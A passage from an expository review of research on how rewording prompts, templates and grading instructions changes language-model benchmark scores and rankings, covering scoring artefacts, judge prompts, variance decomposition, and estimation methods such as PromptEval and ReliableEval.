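GPT-3.5-Turbo's style doesn't seem to explain the results. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried paraphrases written by people on 14 further tasks, and the agreement between rankings again varied widely, from 0.32 to 0.91. The differences between wordings were significant in half of those tasks.

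The scoring may explain more. On the BIG-bench tasks, a program compared each answer with the correct one character by character, so a right answer in an unexpected form scored zero. Mizrahi and colleagues call this method "somewhat strict" but fair. They also put an example of the expected answer format into every BIG-Bench Hard prompt, and rankings agreed better there than on LMENTRY. This is consistent with badly formatted answers causing some of the instability, but doesn't prove it, because the BIG-Bench Hard tests also left out the smallest models and used different tasks.

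### Varying several format choices together

A multiple-choice prompt involves several choices of format, and testing them one at a time could miss combinations that work unusually well or badly. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five of them together. It used 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 ways of separating them, 6 orders, and 13 phrasings of the instructions, with either no solved examples or five before the question. That makes 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 prompts for each question. *DOVE* applied these to 7,800 questions from well-known benchmarks and published about 250 million answers from five families or sizes of small open models. The computing alone would have cost more than $25,000 on a commercial service, which helps explain the interest in methods such as PromptEval that estimate the spread of scores across prompts from part of the data.

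The most striking result is that OLMo's scores ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Phrasing alone probably doesn't explain this range, because one of the six orders of the answer options always puts the correct option first. A model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with an order that always puts the correct option elsewhere. Reordering the options doesn't change the correct answer to any question, but keeping the correct answer in the same position throughout the test lets a model's preference for certain positions raise or lower its score.

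To isolate the effect of each choice, Habba and colleagues averaged scores over all the others. For the model Mistral, the best and worst phrasings then differed by 8 points, far less than 98 but more than the gap between many competing models. The best choice also varied by model. OLMoE scored highest when Greek letters labelled the options, while Mistral scored higher with two other kinds of label. Solved examples made scores more stable, but scores still varied by more than 20 points in every dataset where Habba and colleagues plotted the comparison.

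The benchmarks' original prompts were also unrepresentative of the set. In 35 of 57 MMLU subjects, Mistral's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over the variants. An evaluator who used only that prompt would have overestimated how well the model performs with other formats.

DOVE contains some questions that a model got right under every variation and some that it got wrong under every one. Habba and colleagues suggest treating the second group as inherently hard for that model. Rewording one of these questions gives an evaluator almost no new information. If a model gets a question right under about half of the variations, it could get that question right or wrong in a test with one prompt.

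### When the scoring rule causes the change

Suppose a program extracts the repaired query by looking for a line that starts with `SELECT`. Under wording 2, a model returns the whole query and passes. Under the casual wording 3, it replies only that `= NULL` should be `IS NULL`, so the program finds no query and marks the reply wrong. The model's ability to repair the query then looks sensitive to tone, although both replies gave the correct fix.

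Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that failures of this kind account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They point out that developers train current models on instructions in many formats, so huge effects from small format changes would be odd. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts into 12 templates that differ in their instructions, option labels and requests for an answer. Seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues compared conventional scoring with scoring by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. This judge read the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

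The conventional method for their multiple-choice benchmarks was likelihood scoring. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, so the model writes nothing. With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The template effect of 4 points in the 1,000-call example lies between these two standard deviations.

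Hua and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. Identical rankings give 1. With only four models, swapping two neighbours already lowers the value to 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates, along with a check in which people judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

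| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of correlations, because they cover the same models. Much of the further rise in the next column comes from adding three commercial models, which can make a ranking more stable because they are easy to tell apart from the small open ones. On GPQA-Diamond, rankings of the four similar models still agreed only moderately after the scoring changed.

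The experiment also changed the model's task, since the model only ranks the given options under likelihood scoring but writes an answer for a judge. Some of the improvement could come from letting the model write. A result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, suggests that the scoring rule also matters. The conventional program for MATH used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings agreed across templates as closely as the judge's did (0.96 for both). An evaluator may therefore not need a language model as a judge if a program can recognise every correct form of the answer.

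Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) give the cleanest demonstration in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, because they re-scored the same answers. They gave small open models five variants of each prompt: a paraphrase, a different order of instructions, three added examples, an indirect framing, and a changed format that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, five models averaged 80% accuracy on the first four variants and 14% on the last, where all five scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

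The scorer read only the first character of each reply. A reply that begins with reasoning starts with a word like "Let" or "First", so the scorer marked it wrong even when its final answer was correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two fixes. Searching the replies for phrases such as "Final answer" brought the average back to 76%. Adding such a phrase to the end of the reasoning and making the model complete it with one of the four letters brought the average to 81%, slightly above that of the other variants. A reader who saw only the original scores could have concluded that step-by-step reasoning makes models much worse at answering science questions.

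### Likelihood scoring and the wording of the answers

Another weakness of likelihood scoring is that an option's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Janeiro and colleagues give the example of the Portuguese word for "bus", *ônibus* in Brazil and *autocarro* in Portugal. A model trained mainly on Brazilian text will assign a higher probability to *ônibus*, so its score depends on which word the benchmark uses.

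They tested this by training some models from scratch on English documents and others on a machine translation of the same documents into Spanish, so the models should know roughly the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. Three common ways of adjusting the probabilities left gaps of 4.4 to 8 points. But when the models had to write their answers, the scores were 33.1% and 33.2%.

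These last scores are much lower because a written answer had to match the reference exactly, so they don't establish that the two models know the same amount. The translation may also have lost some content. Still, the models learned from the same documents, and one scoring method produced a gap between them that another didn't.

The remedy Janeiro and colleagues propose, ParaEval, gives every option up to five alternative wordings besides the original and scores it by the most probable one:

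$$\hat{s}_i = \max_{j}\ \log P\!\left(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\right)$$

Here q is the question and the a's are the versions of option *i*. A program removes duplicates and any version that matches a different option. This prevents obvious confusions but doesn't verify that each version kept its meaning. Under ParaEval, the gaps between models with matched training shrank to less than 1 point. Janeiro and colleagues found similar effects of answer wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

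ParaEval rewords the wrong options too, so the correct answer gets no special advantage. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase, the smallest model's accuracy rose by about 8 points. They take this as evidence that the models knew more than the benchmark had shown. But some of that gain is automatic, because choosing the most probable of several wordings for one option raises its chances whether or not the model knows the answer. ParaEval's score measures whether the model prefers the right answer when every option has its most probable wording. Measuring how the model copes with an unfavourable wording requires another test.

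### What remains after better scoring

The argument about scoring explains many changes in averages and rankings, but the human check by Hua and colleagues shows that answers to individual questions still change. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, which Hua and colleagues read as little variation. That reading seems too generous for GPQA-Diamond, where only 52% stayed the same, at least for anybody who needs to know whether a model can answer a particular question.

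An average score can stay stable even when individual answers change, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. In the notation of the 1,000-call example, good scoring seems to remove most of the template effect but not the *w* term, which still matters when an evaluation has only a few cases.

Some of these flips may have little to do with the particular wording. Gemma-2 has only 9 billion parameters and GPQA-Diamond is difficult, so the model was probably guessing on many questions, and any small change to the text can alter a guess. Hua and colleagues always took the model's most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness between runs. They therefore had no randomly sampled repeat runs to show whether answers to the same questions would have flipped without a rewording.

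Rewording individual questions instead of a shared template can also lower the average score. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen2.5, paraphrase questions for each other and left the answer options unchanged. Both models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrases, on about 300 questions from each half of ARC. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The scoring was fairly careful, using a program that looked for a letter in a specified field and had a fallback for answers in the wrong format.

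One explanation is that the models had seen the original questions in training and partly recognised them. Another is that the paraphrases were worse questions. The automatic checks covered only whether the paraphrases were non-empty, different from the original and long enough, not whether they kept its meaning. When Navarro Carranza read some of them, he found cases where the rewriting had added or dropped information. A question that has lost a necessary fact is a different, harder question, so the 6 to 10 points may overstate the effect of wording. Mizrahi and colleagues discarded between 10% and 16% of their generated instructions, which gives an idea of how often such errors can occur.

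Karmakar and Chatterjee also report large differences after setting aside the variant that broke their scorer. They gave ten models 500 examples from each of five benchmarks and measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores across the four remaining variants. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the gap was 3 points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 50 for Mistral-7B and 92 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, every model had a gap of at least 24 points.

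The same caution applies to these figures as to the collapse on ARC-Challenge. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason before it answers, so a scorer designed for immediate answers could easily fail on it under some variants and not others. One variant also adds three solved examples, which can teach a model the expected format or even something about the task. The small gaps on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, partly reflect low scores. Mistral-7B's gap was only 1.4 points, but it answered about 28% of the questions correctly, which left little room for its score to fall.

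Whether an evaluator should repair the scoring depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what a model knows, a correct answer in the wrong format is still correct. But if a company plans to feed the answers into a program that reads only the first character, the drop to 14% is a reasonable estimate of what will happen.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined how rewording the prompt affects language models used as judges. They took published instructions for judging dialogues, answers to questions, summaries and other texts, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, then acted as judges on 12 datasets.

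Subasic and colleagues checked the equivalence of their prompts more thoroughly than researchers did in most of these experiments. Three annotators rated how far each pair of prompts required the same judgement, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Ten people also made the judgements themselves using the reworded instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 on a multi-rater version of kappa, so people mostly treated the prompts as the same task.

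When the language models judged the same material five times with an unchanged prompt and almost no randomness, agreement was 0.89. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task and model (the running text gives 0.24). In some settings, rewording the prompt reversed which of two models the judge preferred. Repeating an unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave an agreement of 0.39, so randomness alone can lower agreement about as much as rewording does.

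Some of the paraphrases may have changed the standard. One original prompt's criterion is whether a response is "understandable", and the paraphrase changes this to "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a difference in the verdicts would be partly legitimate. A rating of 76 out of 100 is low enough to allow such differences.

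The kind of judgement matters for the remedy that Hua and colleagues propose. Agreement was 0.28 for open-ended ratings of quality, 0.47 for comparing an answer with a known correct one, and 0.69 for checking whether an answer follows from given evidence. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had the comparatively easy task of deciding whether an answer matched the correct one it was given, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones. When Hua and colleagues replaced the judge on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini, the rankings barely changed, although the spread across templates for one tested model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 2 points to 0.5. They did not test the effect of rewording the judge's prompt. An evaluator who grades essays or advice with a single judge prompt has less reason for confidence, and could grade a sample with several versions of the prompt to find out how much the verdicts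 depend on the wording.

### Rewording a test of behaviour

Behaviour evaluations have the same problem, but no correct answer to settle it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks of social bias. In a typical prompt, a school is hiring a mathematics teacher and the model must choose between Mary and James, with no other information about either. The measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference between groups and either extreme means the model always favours one of them.

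Marcuzzi and colleagues prepared 54 variations of the prompt templates and focused on ten models with between 14 and 120 billion parameters. They sampled 25 answers to each prompt and presented the two options in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first. Asking the models to reason step by step made their preferences in these forced choices stronger and more stable across rewordings.

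More stable answers, usually a good sign in a capability evaluation, here mean that a model is biased in much the same way however the user phrases the request. A result that is stable across wordings may also not generalize to other cases. Most of the bias disappeared on several of the benchmarks when the models judged one person at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?"), which is a different case, not just a different wording, under the definitions used here.

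### Stronger models, open-ended tasks and agents

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, so the results may not hold for the best current ones. Among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relationship between size and sensitivity. The correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks, and with ten models none of these values was statistically significant. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had a gap of 8 points, a sixth of the gap for Mistral-7B, a model nearly twice its size.

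Hua and colleagues tested models with a wider range of ability on ARC-Challenge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 to 1.1 points for the four open models and 0.4 to 0.5 for the three commercial ones. The stronger models' scores varied somewhat less, but these models also answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so they had few uncertain answers that a rewording could change. A harder test might have shown more variation.

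However, according to Janeiro and colleagues, *Brittlebench*, a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues, found that changes that preserve a prompt's meaning lowered the performance of frontier models by up to 12% and changed the models' relative ranking in most comparisons.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) measures how far a model's invented creatures depart from animals on Earth, and it includes models from September 2026. Three language models read each description and check ten features, such as whether the creature has legs, and each departure earns a point. There is no correct answer, so the test is closer to a measure of behaviour than of capability. It avoids the problem of rigid matching, and the three judges agreed closely.

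The original prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five rewordings by hand and collected ten answers to each from ten models, compared with thirty for the original. They avoided words that suggest strangeness, such as "extraterrestrial", or narrow the category, such as "animal", but did not separately test whether readers took the prompts to mean the same thing. The table gives the scores for three models, and the last column gives the average of the published scores for all ten.

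| Wording | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Mistral Large 4 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.07 | 4.26 | 5.16 | 4.10 |
| A: picture an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" | 4.10 | 6.57 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| B: describe a creature on another planet | 2.53 | 3.80 | 6.27 | 4.28 |
| C: imagine a "living being" that evolved on "a planet other than Earth" | 5.07 | 4.50 | 7.67 | 5.50 |
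| D: describe what a creature looks like and how it lives | 2.13 | 3.97 | 7.97 | 4.55 |
| E: envision a creature on an alien world | 4.27 | 3.93 | 5.27 | 4.34 |

All ten models scored higher under wording A than under the original, by an average of 2.4 points out of 10, but the two rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.88). Across all 15 pairs of wordings, the median correlation was 0.75, and a model's score typically differed by about 1.2 points. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen had set a standard in advance of a correlation of at least 0.9 and an average difference of at most 1 point, and only one pair met it. They note that with ten answers per wording, chance could have lowered some of the correlations.

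The two wordings with the highest averages, A and C, are also the only two that replace "creature" with a broader term and mention Earth. An organism could be a fungus or a bacterium, neither of which has legs, and mentioning Earth may prompt the model to describe something unlike life there. A and C are arguably new cases, and if so, the higher scores would be a sensible response to a different request.

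This doesn't explain everything. The averages for the four wordings with "creature" lie within half a point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra scored 2.13 under wording D and 4.27 under E. Its scores for the original prompt had a standard deviation of about 1, so an average of ten answers should have a standard error of roughly 0.3, and a difference of 2 points is unlikely to be chance. It ranked last under D and fifth under E. Positions in the middle and near the bottom of the ranking changed with the wording, but Ministral 3, which had a clear lead, was first or second under all six wordings.

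The best evidence so far on agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools, comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They separate consistency (the same behaviour over repeat runs) from robustness (stable behaviour when conditions change). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, changed the format of the data, and simulated faults such as a service that fails to respond.

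Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that the agents often coped well with technical faults but could fail or take different actions when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The comment gives no separate figures for rewording, so it doesn't show whether newer agents have become less sensitive to it.

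Better answer matching solves less of the problem for agents than for multiple-choice questions, because a rewording can change what an agent does. If it leads an agent to delete a record it should have kept, reinterpreting the agent's final message won't restore the record. Evaluators can still check whether the grading is right, and the Princeton team found grading errors in one customer service benchmark.

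## Measured variance and estimates from partial data

The 1,000-call example used invented variance components, but planning a real evaluation requires measured ones, which several researchers published in 2026. Others have worked out how to estimate a model's scores across many wordings by running only a small part of the possible tests.

### How much of the error comes from wording

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to several evaluations. In two of them, Messing crossed the cases with several wordings, models and settings, and calculated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score.

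| Source of error | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases differ | 79.9% | 20.8% (within a category) |
| Models (MMLU) or judges (AILuminate) differ overall | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| Particular cases affect particular models or judges | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Wordings shift the scores overall | 2.7% (all wording effects together) | under 0.5% |
| Wordings affect particular judges | no judges | 12.4% |

The MMLU experiment is a capability evaluation with 200 questions, four templates, three models, three temperatures and eight repeat runs. Average accuracy across the templates ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the choice of questions contributed about thirty times as much error as the wording.

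Messing also wrote a fifth template, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it broke off before they were complete, and scoring them as wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this template because it changed the answer format, which is reasonable if the claim concerns what the models know. But this exclusion determined whether wording looked like a minor source of error or the main one.

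AILuminate is a behaviour evaluation that tests whether models give unsafe answers in 12 categories of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes it, funded Messing's salary for this work. Messing collected 141 answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three language models judge each answer under five wordings of the grading instructions. Messing varied only the judges' prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the four tested models would have responded to reworded requests.

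Together, the last two rows of the table show that changing the grading instructions hardly moved the average verdict of the three judges but affected the judges differently. If a phrase makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the two shifts cancel in the average. If an evaluator uses only one judge, that judge's shift stays in the result.

Messing used these components to project the standard error of 360 other designs for AILuminate. The baseline used one judge, one wording and one run for each of the 141 answers. Using three judges with three wordings each would lower the error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing that to five wordings and eight repeat runs would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. An evaluator could also lower the baseline error by 9% at no extra cost by using fewer cases and more judges.

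For MMLU, Messing simulated three ways of allocating an evaluation budget. Running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan based on the variance components. Running as many questions as possible once each was simpler, but it stopped improving after all 200 questions had been used. The plan based on variance components then added other templates and, at larger budgets, had about half the error of the single-run plan. This comparison probably overstates the advantage, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a real evaluator would not run out at 200. The gain is more relevant to small benchmarks that are hard to extend with new cases.

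A third experiment used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Language models judged 4,676 of these pairs of answers, and Messing checked how often a conventional 95% interval, based on one judge and one wording, contained the average over all judges and wordings. The interval did reasonably well with 100 pairs per model, but with 2,000 it contained that average only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording, which differed slightly from the overall average, just as a shared template slightly shifted all 1,000 answers in the earlier example.

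Messing also reanalysed the results of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents tasks on a computer's command line. Each model had run under several harnesses, the software that gives an agent its standing instructions and tools and runs its steps. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only repeat runs of the same 89 tasks, didn't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. But some harnesses suit some models better than others, and this variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Messing included it, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Harnesses differ in their tools as well as their text, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

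### Shares of single ratings and shares of an average

Wording also accounted for little of the variation in Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which used language models as raters. Sixteen models read transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and rated them on seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour. Hardy and Kim compared each rating with how much the teacher's pupils had learned that year beyond what one would expect, and squared the difference. They then split the variation in these squared errors by source.

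By median estimate, the choice of prompt alone accounted for 2% of the variance and the choice of model for 7%. The largest explained components were combinations, with some models erring on particular aspects of particular transcripts (19%) and some prompts making particular models err on particular transcripts (14%). Another 24% remained unexplained. Like Messing, Hardy and Kim found no wording that was much better or worse overall, but in the classroom study the prompt still affected individual ratings in ways that are hard to predict.

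The percentages probably differ mainly because they describe different things. Hardy and Kim's describe individual ratings, while Messing's describe an average over many cases, in which an effect specific to one case mostly cancels. In the 1,000-call example, a template effect of 4 points makes up less than 1% of the variance of a single answer, but 62% of the variance of an average over 50 scenarios with 20 cases each and one template. The share from random variation between runs falls from 45% to 4%. A prompt share of 2% in individual ratings therefore doesn't show that one prompt is enough for an average score. Messing's 2.7% for MMLU also assumes four templates. With one, the wording terms would be four times as large, or about a tenth of the total.

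The prompts differed too. Messing required all wordings to keep the task, answer format and amount of reasoning the same, whereas Hardy and Kim compared prompting techniques, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. This should, if anything, have made Hardy and Kim's prompt component larger. However, no prompt could have improved results much on the outcome they used, learning gains, which are hard to measure and depend on much that a transcript doesn't contain. The models also agreed with each other more than with expert human raters, and changing the prompt can't remove an error that most models make under most prompts.

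The 2% is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. Hardy and Kim take this as a sign that prompts occasionally cause large errors. A simpler explanation is that a handful of prompts can't show how much prompts differ in general. The seven aspects of teaching have a similarly wide interval (1% to 62%), while the sixteen models have a much narrower one (2% to 18%). An evaluator who wants a usable estimate of the wording component probably needs well over seven wordings in the pilot.

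### Error that extra cases cannot reduce

Evaluators usually respond to noisy scores from a language model judge by adding more cases. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that this can help only up to a point, and measures where that point is. Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The requests came from four sets, three of them well-known benchmarks of open-ended requests, and the study used about 350,000 judgments.

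Anand's measure of reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. If the evaluator uses one judge and adds cases without limit, reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}}$$

The first component is how much the systems really differ, and the second is how much judges differ in which systems they favour. The formula doesn't include the number of cases, because a judge who favours one system's style does so on every case. The table shows this ceiling and how many judges an evaluator would need to reach 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 cases and three runs.

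| Source of the cases | Ceiling with one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Cases that Anand selected for separating systems well | 0.75 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 |

These values depend heavily on which judges are in the pool. Anand had deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, a single judge could exceed 0.8 on every set except MT-Bench, where the ceiling was 0.798 and the evaluator would need five judges. The formula guarantees that some ceiling exists, but whether it is low enough to matter depends on the benchmark and the judges.

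Changing the grading procedure can help more than adding judges. Anand first used the same general grading instructions for all the benchmarks. Switching to MT-Bench's own template, which has a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on the same material. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each separately, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second, so an evaluator has to run both orders.

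The same algebra applies to a template that suits some models better than others. If an evaluator compares models under a single template, adding cases can't show that another template would have favoured a different model. For example, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" helped one Flan-T5 model and hurt another. Anand's study doesn't measure the size of such effects, because it treats each prompt configuration of a model as a separate system.

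Anand also found that the service forwarding requests to the judges stored earlier replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeat runs returned an identical copy. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### PromptEval: estimating a score for every template

The studies above ran every combination, and the number of model calls this takes grows quickly. Scoring a model under each of 100 templates normally means running the whole benchmark 100 times. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates all 100 scores from about 1% of those calls.

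The method starts from a table with one row for each template and one column for each case. A cell contains 1 if the model answers that case correctly under that template, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a row is the model's score under that template. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so with 100 templates the table has about 25,000 cells, and the evaluator might fill in 200 of them.

PromptEval chooses these cells so that no template or case gets left out. It first picks a template at random from those with the fewest runs so far. Then, among the cases that template hasn't had yet, it picks one at random from those with the fewest runs. With 200 cells and 100 templates, every template gets two cases.

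Two answers give very little information about a template. Suppose the model would score 70% under each of the 100 templates. With two answers per template, about 9 templates would show 0%, 42 would show 50% and 49 would show 100%. The raw averages would make the model look extremely sensitive to wording when it was not sensitive at all.

PromptEval therefore combines information from the whole table. It fits the item response formula from earlier, with the steepness set to 1 and the template as the test taker, so θ now measures how favourable a template is for the model. If a template failed two cases that other templates also failed, the formula attributes the failures mostly to the cases.

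The simplest form still requires estimating 100 values of θ and 250 case difficulties from only 200 answers. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried calculating θ from features of the template, so that similar templates get similar values. The features were either counts, such as the number of line breaks or colons, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the meaning of a text. The versions with features generally gave the best estimates, although the counts worked poorly on LMENTRY.

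The next step fills the empty cells with the predicted probabilities. The estimated score for template *i* is the average of its row of J cases, using the real results Y where they exist and the predictions P̂ elsewhere:

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{run}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{not run}} \hat{P}_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases and the model got 6 of 10 right under one template. If the formula predicts an average of 72% on the other 90 cases, the estimate is (6 + 64.8)/100, or 70.8%. This is higher than the observed 60% because the 10 cases were harder than average. Sorting the estimates for all the templates gives the distribution of scores, and the evaluator can then read off the median or any other percentile.

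Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method by comparing its estimates with complete tables. They ran 15 open models on MMLU under 100 templates. For BIG-Bench Hard and LMENTRY, they used the data Mizrahi and colleagues had published, with 136 to 259 templates. They tried budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 calls per task.

PromptEval estimated the distribution much better than the raw averages did. With 200 calls it estimated the median accurately, but the highest and lowest percentiles usually needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues report that accurate percentiles take two to four times as many calls as running one template on every case, and about twice as many for MMLU. They show the errors only in charts, and the scale of the MMLU chart runs from 0 to 8 points. An evaluator who needs to be within 1 point should therefore check the errors on similar data before choosing a budget.

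In a repeat of the test with a fifth of the templates, PromptEval still did better than the raw averages, but by a smaller margin. With fewer templates, each one gets more cases, so sharing information between templates helps less.

The item response formula assumes that a template makes every case easier or harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but Hardy and Kim found that the effect of a prompt depended on the transcript. The proof that PromptEval's estimates approach the true values also assumes that the formula is correct. Errors in individual cells can still partly cancel, because the method only uses the average of each row. But an evaluator shouldn't use the predictions to decide whether a model can solve a particular case under a particular wording.

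In the complete tables, scores averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every one. But within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. This fits with the small share of variance that Messing attributed to wording. A template that raises scores in one subject can lower them in another, so much of the variation cancels out in an average over many subjects.

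### ReliableEval: when to stop adding variants

PromptEval needs a statistical model of when answers are right. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler procedure that works with any scoring method. The evaluator runs the benchmark under randomly drawn prompt variants and uses a rule to determine how many are enough.

By their definition, n variants are enough if the average score over n random variants is unlikely to differ much from the average over all acceptable variants. They suggest allowing a 10% chance that the difference exceeds 1 percentage point. They apply the same condition to the variance of the scores, where it has little effect. When the scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, their variance is only 0.0016, so an estimate of it is very unlikely to be off by 0.01.

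After choosing the margin and probability, the evaluator decides which parts of the prompt may vary. For multiple-choice questions, Lior and colleagues varied the phrasing of the instructions and the order, labels and separators of the options. The evaluator then runs one reference model under 100 random variants. For every n from 1 to 100, a program draws subsets of n variants and records how far each subset's average score is from the average for all 100. The required number is the smallest n for which 95% of the subsets are within the margin, which is a little stricter than the 90% in the definition. Finally, the evaluator runs all the models under that many variants and reports the range of scores as well as the average.

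Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so the choice of variant could determine which of two models scored higher. The SimpleQA results don't isolate the effect of wording, though, because each run also used a different random sample of 1,000 questions.

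The required number of variants differed between benchmarks and between models on the same benchmark, so a reference model's number is useful only if that model resembles the others. The small Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that a cheap model can give a safe estimate for an expensive one. But these two models come from the same developer, and other pairs may behave differently. A cheap reference would save money, since the runs with Llama 3.3 70B cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other four models.

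A rough formula shows why the required number varies so much. If scores have a standard deviation of s across variants and the margin is ε, the rule asks for about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

variants, as long as there is a large supply. For a margin of 1 point, the standard deviation of 28 points that Hua and colleagues found for Gemma-2 with likelihood scoring requires about 3,000 variants, while the 0.5 points they found with a judge requires only one. The 4-point template effect from the 1,000-call example would require about 60.

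ReliableEval's rule can't return 3,000, because it takes all its subsets from the same 100 variants. A subset of 100 contains all of them, so its average can't differ from the full average. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the rule would return about 97, and with 4 points about 40. Those numbers are correct for estimating the average of these 100 variants, but too low for estimating the average of the much larger set that the 100 are supposed to represent. An evaluator who gets a result close to 100 should draw more variants and apply the rule again.

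### Recommended numbers

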